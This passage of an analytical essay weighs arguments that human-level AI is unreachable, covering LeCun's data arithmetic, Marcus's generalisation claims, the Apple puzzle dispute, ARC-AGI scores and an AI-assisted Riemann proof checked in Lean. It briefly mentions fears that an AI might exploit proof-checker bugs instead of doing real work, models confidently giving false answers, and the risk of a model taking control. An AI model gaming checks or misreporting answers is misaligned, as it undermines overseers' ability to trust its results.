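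LeCun's confidence rests on more than specialisation. He dismissed the danger of extinction in an October 2026 interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The Decoder quotes a separate reason he has given, that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. That objection is to the last step of the chain, the loss of control, and someone who believed in general intelligence could make it too.

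### Limits on speed

Kelly and Chollet also argue that even a very intelligent machine would improve the world, and itself, only gradually. This argument would still apply if someone built an AGI tomorrow. It lowers the probability, in the chain, that superintelligence soon follows AGI, which Gödel's theorem and the mathematics of complex systems do not affect.

Kelly calls it "thinkism" to believe that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking, because the experiments take months or years and cells won't grow faster for a cleverer scientist. Physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and someone has to check them against reality. He thinks inventing better minds will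 take experiments and trial and error too.

Chollet's version of the argument is that bottlenecks limit self-improvement. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improving systems are real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving. But he argues that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part soon makes another part the bottleneck. In his essay, he adds that science has advanced at a steady rate despite ever more effort, which raises the separate question of diminishing returns to research.

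A simple formula shows how strong a bottleneck can be. Let w be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for experiments, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

If waiting takes 40% of the time and thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the project goes only about 2.5 times faster. Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might advance AI 50 times faster. By this formula, that requires waiting to take only about 2% of the time now. He expects such researchers to find ways to wait less, for instance by running smaller experiments that finish sooner. Much of the disagreement depends on how far AI researchers can shrink their experiments and still learn what they need from them.

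AI research also supports Kelly's argument less well than his own examples do. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to grow cells or build a collider, though large experiments still take weeks and a great deal of computing power. His argument works best against a takeoff within hours or days. But a fast takeoff can also last a few years, which leaves time for many rounds of experiments, and Kelly agrees that AI will significantly speed up discovery.

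He wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence that AI's abilities were improving exponentially, only that the resources people put into it were growing that way. He was describing the evidence of the time, and newer measurements could overturn his claim. Exponential growth may not be necessary for trouble either, since steady progress could still become too fast for people to follow.

Kelly still puts the probability of a superhuman AI taking over above zero, and he supports work on giving AIs values that match ours. He compares the risk to that of an asteroid strike, which justifies paying some people to watch the sky but shouldn't determine how we plan cities. Whether the comparison is right depends on how likely an AI takeover is, and the claim that no intelligence is general gives little reason to think it less likely.

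## LeCun and Marcus: language models cannot reach human-level intelligence

LeCun argues that large language models learn from the wrong kind of data and in the wrong way, so making them bigger will never bring them to the human level. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that ordinary neural networks do not reliably apply what they have learned outside the range of their training data. Their arguments are the best-known case for the method version of the no-path argument.

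LeCun and Marcus attribute the failures of language models to causes that they expect to persist however large the models become. This makes their case stronger than a list of chatbot mistakes would be, because developers often fix particular mistakes within months. Text records only a small, abstract part of what people know about the world. Learning to continue a text does not teach a model what its own actions will cause. And a network that learns from examples may learn patterns that hold in those examples without learning the general rule behind them. If all this is right, a model 100 times larger would do better on familiar problems but still fail on unfamiliar ones.

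### A child's eyes and the internet's text

In November 2026 LeCun repeated a calculation he has used for years, reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that a typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and that 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. He counts three bytes per token and puts the total at about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain.

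The sums are:

- Text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 TB.
- Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB.

The two amounts are roughly equal, as LeCun says. The figure of 16,000 hours is reasonable, since it comes to 11 hours a day. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone, because such a model lacks a solid intuitive understanding of physics, causes and space.

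However, equal totals can't show that text provides too little data. After taking in about the same number of bytes, a language model can write working software, while a four-year-old usually can't read but can stack blocks and find a hidden toy. At most, the calculation shows that the kind of data matters more than the amount.

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child's view of a room hardly changes from one moment to the next, and software can shrink raw video to a hundredth of its size with little visible loss. Text carries much more information per byte. The sentence "Unsupported objects fall" is 24 bytes long and states something that babies need months to learn by watching. LeCun could fairly reply that someone who knows only the sentence can't tell which way a particular stack of plates will topple. LeCun also says that a person would need several thousand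 years to read what a model reads, but reading 20 trillion words at 250 words a minute without sleep would take about 150,000 years.

People who are blind from birth are harder for LeCun to explain. They receive none of the 115 TB of visual data, and touch and hearing carry much less data than sight, yet they grow up with normal intelligence and a good understanding of objects and space. Developing that intelligence apparently doesn't require a huge quantity of sensory data, though it may still require contact with the physical world. LeCun's calculation also leaves out that children start with brains that evolution has shaped for learning about that world.

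### World models

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to build such systems, and raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding for his new company, AMI (also known as AMI Labs). Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, writes that the company is based in Paris and is developing world models for industry.

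Video is harder to predict than text in one respect. A language model chooses the next token from a fixed list and can give each candidate a probability, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. If a camera pans across a park, no system can predict the position of every leaf, and one that minimizes its average error across pixels produces a blur.

LeCun therefore wants the system to predict a summary of the next frame, without the unpredictable detail. In his design, an encoder E turns a frame x into a list of numbers that describes it. A predictor P takes this description and an action a, and estimates the description of the following frame, x′. Training reduces the error

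‖P(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖².

An encoder that gave every frame the same description would make this error zero and learn nothing, so the training method also has to keep the descriptions varied. Once trained, the system can plan by trying many sequences of actions in the predictor, comparing the results with a description of the goal, and carrying out the sequence whose predicted result comes closest.

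This is a plausible way to give a machine foresight, and researchers have made some version of it work. In 2025, LeCun's former colleagues at Meta trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video. After training on about 62 more hours of video from a robot arm, it could guide arms to pick up objects and put them down in laboratories that weren't in its training data. But world models don't yet learn as efficiently as children either. A million hours is more than 60 times what the four-year-old in LeCun's example has seen, and the child can do far more than move objects around a table.

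*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero put online in October 2026. They report that a small model trained on suitable data learned a better representation of the world than a language model 660 times larger. That would be a good reason to fund AMI, but it would not show that the larger model cannot be improved further.

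### Cars and dinner tables

LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table the first time someone asks. Both tasks have proved very hard for machines that can pass law exams. LeCun thinks the teenager learns quickly because she already has a world model. She knows before her first lesson that a car going too fast round a bend will leave the road, so she doesn't have to learn it by crashing.

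Self-driving cars exist, but their history supports LeCun's point that machines need far more practice than people do. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, after its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours covers perhaps 600 miles in that time.

For a company that wants to sell a product, the difference matters less than it seems. Waymo paid for those miles once and can copy the result to every car, whereas each teenager has to learn from scratch. Inefficient learning makes a skill expensive to acquire, but not impossible. The inefficiency is a more serious problem for skills that offer little chance to practise, such as handling a kind of emergency that has happened only twice.

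Robots also lag for reasons that have little to do with language models. Hands are hard to build, robots break things when they make mistakes, and nobody has recorded the forces in billions of everyday movements the way people have written down billions of sentences. A shortage of suitable data could produce the same gap even if the learning method were sound.

### Marcus on rules and examples

One of Marcus's early experiments shows what he thinks is missing. He trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, but used only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see 0110 → 0110 and 1010 → 1010 expect 1111 to give 1111. The network tended to output 1110. Each output digit had its own connections, and those for the last digit had learned only to produce 0.

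A conventional program would store the rule as "output = x", where the variable x can stand for any number, so it would copy odd numbers as easily as even ones. Marcus uses the term "symbol manipulation" for this ability to apply an operation to any value. He and his colleagues found signs of it in seven-month-old babies. The babies heard two minutes of nonsense syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga", then reacted differently to new syllables depending on whether they followed the same pattern. Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

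Modern language models easily pass the copying test because they have a mechanism, called attention, that can copy any token from one place in a text to another. Marcus makes the broader claim that some version of the same weakness remains and will appear when a problem is longer, rarer or stranger than those in the training data. Researchers at Apple ran an experiment in 2025 that seemed to confirm this.

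### The Apple puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. They chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

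They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that did not reason at length, and also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to about zero.

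Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, which takes 255. In River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake after about four. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point.

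The contrast between the puzzles fits Marcus's view. Three-pair River Crossing has a much shorter solution than eight-disk Hanoi, so a solver with a general method should find it easier. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing with more than two pairs may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

### The replies

Within days Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, answered that the models had failed at typing rather than reasoning. Claude Opus, another of Anthropic's models, did most of the writing. The reply makes three main points:

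- Full solutions to large Hanoi puzzles are very long, and some models stopped early and stated that they were doing so to keep the answer short.
- With a boat that holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team had nevertheless included such puzzles and marked the models wrong.
- Several models succeeded on a 15-disk Hanoi puzzle when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves.

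The point about impossible puzzles is correct, and marking a model wrong for not solving them was a bad mistake. But impossible puzzles can't explain failures on the three-pair puzzle, which has a solution. The length limit doesn't explain much either. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of what the models could write. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. He also ran too few trials of the program test to draw firm statistical conclusions, and the Hanoi program is a textbook exercise that the models had surely seen many times.

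Lawsen's formula is more useful than his argument about length. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the chance of T correct steps in a row is pᵀ. Such a model, if it gets 1% of its moves wrong, will solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. A small, steady error rate could therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning. It would also explain why giving the models the procedure didn't help, since their problem was carrying it out. LeCun has used the same formula to argue that long answers from language models are bound to go wrong, but that follows only if the model can't notice and fix its mistakes.

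Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and their results partly support each side. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, to rule out length as the problem, and ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling at four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly.

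The results for River Crossing were different. They tested only solvable puzzles and found that the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which can require 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, which the Apple team had used for three pairs. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

The models of 2025 had a weakness in carrying out long procedures exactly, but they were not generally unable to handle large or unfamiliar puzzles. Many people would also make a slip somewhere in 255 moves, as Marcus granted when he praised the study. To avoid this, they would use pen and paper or write a program, and language models can now do the equivalent.

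### ARC-AGI

In 2019 Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI-1, for the ability that Marcus thinks language models lack. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old tasks helps little. Most people find the tasks fairly easy.

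For years language models did badly on the ARC-AGI benchmark. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, held a $1 million contest to find out whether AGI would need new ideas. During the 2024 contest the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). That December, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, had more complex rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that 1,455 teams joined that year's contest and the best entry scored 24%. They say the year's main advance was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its attempt at a single task. Scores were clearly rising, although they aren't strictly comparable when the task sets and amounts of computing power differ. By December 2025 the start-up Poetiq had used GPT-5.2 to reach 75% on the public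 tasks, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). IntuitionLabs lists a score of 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on hidden tasks in the 2026 contest, where entries had to run offline, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions, rose from below 1% within months. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures. The table shows later scores from ARC Prize and Faisal in two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes, while in the other it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

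| Model | Standard setup | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The standard setup lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms. The other setup is closer to how people play, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

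*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that lets a language model learn a game it has never encountered. The model tries a few actions, guesses the rules and tests the guess with more actions. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files, which it rereads later. The network does not change during the game. The system used a freely available model, ran without internet access on a single graphics processor, and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard.

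These results count against Marcus's broader claim as well as Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unseen material. They would be weaker evidence if a company had trained its model on thousands of similar games, because the hidden games would then be less novel than they look. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She gives the example of a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

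### What AI researchers thought in 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Seventy-six percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics often cite this as evidence that experts don't expect AGI.

But the question was about a method, so a researcher who thought AGI needed one more idea and would arrive in 2028 would have given the same answer as one who thought it would never arrive. The survey also came out around the same time as ARC-AGI-2, when reasoning models were only a few months old. Many respondents probably took "current approaches" to mean larger models trained on more text, and developers have since changed the approach as well as the scale.

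### Models that learn from more than text

LeCun may well be right about training on text alone, but developers now train the leading models on images too. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. And they let models use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each of these changes affects a different part of the argument.

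Developers can add as much video as they can afford to process, which removes the simple version of the data argument. LeCun would reply that a model built to predict tokens will not get a child's understanding from video either. He may be right, but that claim is about the model's design, and the comparison of terabytes does not support it. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind takes a similar position to LeCun's, according to IT之家. He argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that AI systems need to run simulations of a physical world to build intuition before they derive a formula or write code.

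Reinforcement learning weakens LeCun's objection that language models don't learn the consequences of their actions. A model that has written a million programs and been trained on which ones failed has learned something about consequences. This training works best where a computer can run the attempt and check the result, as in programming and mathematics. It works less well for physical tasks such as cooking, or for projects whose success nobody can judge for five years, so LeCun's objection still largely applies to them.

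Language models' ability to use tools is relevant to Marcus's argument. A model that writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi and runs it will get all 255 moves right, because an ordinary computer carries out the steps. The best ARC systems work similarly. For ARC-AGI-2, Frieder's system uses a language model to write small programs that transform the grids, then tests and revises them. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described the unfamiliar games as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. It had built a small world model out of symbols without a separate module for doing so.

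Marcus can reasonably count this as support for his view that networks need symbols. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* provides more. It describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 per task. The program and the previous year's winning network did better together than either did alone. But if a language model that writes and runs code is the kind of hybrid Marcus wanted, developers have already added what he said was missing, and his argument gives no reason to expect such systems to stop improving.

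The part of the argument about efficiency applies best to the systems of 2026. People need few examples to learn a physical skill, and they keep what they learn. Frieder's system learns a game by writing notes to itself, which is more like leaving instructions for a colleague with no memory than becoming a better player. Notes may be enough for a game that lasts an hour, but it is much less clear whether they are enough for a job that takes years to master.

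LeCun and Marcus argue against one method of building intelligent machines, so even if they are right, a system built another way could still reach human-level intelligence. LeCun raised a reported $1 billion to build a different kind of system. How long it would take to reach human-level intelligence another way is a separate question.

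## The Riemann proof and other AI results of 2026 as a test of the argument

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's language model Claude. The problem was 167 years old, and many mathematicians thought it the most important open problem in their subject. LeCun and Marcus expect language models to do poorly on problems unlike those in their training data, so the proof is a good test of the method version of the no-path argument. It is a weaker test of whether machines can match people in every domain, because that also depends on how models do outside mathematics.

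### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these odds gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to n:

Li(n) = ∫₂ⁿ dx / ln x.

Mathematicians proved in 1896 that the percentage error of this estimate shrinks towards zero. The Riemann hypothesis sets a much tighter limit. If π(n) is the true number of primes up to n, then for some constant C,

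|π(n) − Li(n)| ≤ C √n ln n.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this is about as much error as chance would produce if every number x were prime with probability 1/ln x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000, well below the square root of a trillion, which is a million.

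Bernhard Riemann's own version, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, its value is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how the primes fluctuate around the estimate, and a zero off that line would mean larger fluctuations.

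### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

In August Anthropic had asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed to prove it, but raised a lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis.

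The successful attempt took about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline starts with a result from OpenAI's model. Alpöge then worked with an unreleased Claude model, using what Häggström (2026) calls "judicious and patient prompting" in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.

Their argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler related problem, about the number of points on a curve over a finite number system. In its simplest form, the method constructs a polynomial that has each of those points as a repeated zero. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero k times over, there are at most d/k points. But at a repeated zero the polynomial's derivative is also zero, and whole numbers cannot be differentiated, so the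 method had no obvious equivalent for ordinary primes.

Alpöge had found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the matching case in the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which each turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, it suggested a chain of about √X links. A longer chain gives a stronger bound but adds error, and the two effects balance at about that length. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with this decisive idea. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

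A person chose the problem and the starting strategy, and a machine supplied a central idea and much of the rest. The August failure suggests that Alpöge's strategy mattered, but it doesn't show how much, because by November he also had OpenAI's October result to build on and possibly a better model.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as code for the proof checker Lean instead of publishing a paper. The code has 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. He gave up on a version in ordinary prose after it had passed 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes his description of it as an "unreadable travesty of slop".

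Nobody had to read the code to know that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks, which volunteers completed within about a day:

1. The formal statement has to say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
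2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
3. The code has to prove that exact statement, and not an altered one with the same name. Two independent programs compared the statements and found them identical.
4. Every step has to follow from the axioms. Several checkers by different programmers confirmed this.

One of those checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Its creator, Breitner (2026), explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people feared that an AI might exploit a bug to avoid doing the real work. Another checker, nanoda, found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the proof depends (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The check took 28 minutes on a computer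 running 80 threads (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code also proves the corresponding hypothesis for a larger family of functions, which govern such things as how many primes end in 7.

On November 25, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The shorter proof passed the same kinds of check.

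### The rest of the year's mathematics

The proof followed a run of other AI results. In May an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. In July Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the decades-old Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

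OpenAI then released 722 papers on October 6. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to roughly one problem, the model made notable progress on fewer than one in ten. One of the results was already a step toward proving the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians knew that the zeros in question lie within 1/2 of the critical line, and the model proved that they lie within 3/8.

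About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Aaronson wrote in November that nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate.

### Human guidance and checkable problems

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. He points out that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work throughout, and thinks current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines that people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the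 chess champion Garry Kasparov, which also impressed people but did not generalise to much else.

The point about guidance holds for the Riemann proof but not for most of the October results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI obtained most of those by giving a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. People chose those problems, but the model worked out how to solve them on its own.

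The comparison with Deep Blue is also weaker than it looks, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a language model that also writes software and answers questions about law and medicine. Marcus could reply that proving theorems has not made Claude any better at those tasks.

His point about checking is much stronger. When a computer can verify solutions, a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. But a doctor who tries a treatment may wait years to learn whether it helped, and may never be sure.

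Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion from the same fact. He writes, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this includes improving AI. He likens the proof to a company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium is not weapons-grade, but the process that made it may soon enrich uranium further.

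Yudkowsky adds that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to suit machines. This matters for the October release, where the model's successes could come from any of about 4,000 problems. It is less likely to explain the Riemann proof, because for decades beforehand people had named solving the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

Marcus and Yudkowsky largely agree about why AI is so good at mathematics, but they disagree about how much else is testable and how much that matters. Both could be right, since a machine that excelled only at testable tasks would not be an AGI but might still do a great deal of AI research. Much of that research can be tested, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster than the old one or whether a new training method lowers a model's error for the same amount of computing.

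But these tests are slower and less reliable than Lean, as the trouble with SWE-bench Verified showed. Some of the most important questions have no good test, such as whether a model would still behave well if it had a chance to take control. If machines improve fastest at whatever people can test, they may become more capable faster than people gain good reasons to trust them.

Williams thinks the proof may foreshadow faster progress in AI, since it seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable. But he also thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, in which case models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

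### Proof without understanding

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object to calling the result a proof in the full sense. Traditionally, a proof lets a mathematician see why a theorem is true without trusting anyone else. They think a proof should therefore be intelligible and shareable as well as formally correct.

Maier reports that when Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Rubinstein has since written a 265-page guide with help from several AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright. Aaronson expects that people will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

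The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist who blogs under that pen name, disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He argues that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, but that this is no longer true. He compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf so that everyone can try to read it.

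De Toffoli and Duede make a good case about what mathematics is for, but it does little to answer the worry about superintelligence. A machine that reaches correct answers through reasoning nobody can follow is no less capable, and it is harder to supervise. The proof checker Lean lets people rely on a proof they don't understand, but no similar program can confirm that an AI's plan for a country's power grid is safe.

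### Ten abilities

Directly testing whether machines can match human intelligence "across all domains" requires a list of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) offers one, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological theory of human abilities. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Each of ten abilities is worth ten points, so an AGI would score 100.

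| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On-the-spot reasoning means solving new kinds of problems. Long-term memory storage means learning new things and remembering them, and memory retrieval includes recalling facts without making any up.

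GPT-5 already scored full marks in mathematics in 2025. The scale stops at the level of an educated adult, so a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis scores no higher than one that is good at university exercises. The total score measures how broad a system is, and it can stay well below 100 while the system becomes far better than any human at several of the ten abilities.

The total can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Developers can disguise the gap by giving a model a huge amount of text to reread, but that is not the same as learning from experience. Rereading may be enough for some projects. The Riemann proof took six weeks, but the Lean code recorded every lemma exactly, so the model did not have to remember them.

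Some of the 2025 scores are probably too low now. Current models would surely do better at on-the-spot reasoning, given their progress on the ARC games. Long-term memory storage and speed remain weaknesses. The list also leaves out physical skills, where robots are still far behind people.

### Strong and weak results from the same models

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. No human could come close to that score across all the subjects.

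According to the same announcement, the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from Cognition that grades software changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. A change can pass every automatic test and still be hard to read or badly suited to the rest of the program. The score was the highest in Anthropic's comparison, but it leaves a lot of room for improvement in a field where AI is supposed to be strongest.

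Models can have the same trouble when they write for mathematicians. In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settled a longstanding question in geometry. The paper, nearly 100 pages long, was written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was "so poorly written".

Models also vary greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

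Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions. At Astra's rate, it would give false answers to about 24 of the other 40, and at Argon's rate, to one or two. A person who answered questions the way Astra does would soon lose their colleagues' trust. But Argon's low rate shows that language models don't have to guess frequently. And guesses do much less harm in mathematics, where Lean rejects the bad ones, than in fields where nobody will notice them.

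### Claims that AGI has already arrived

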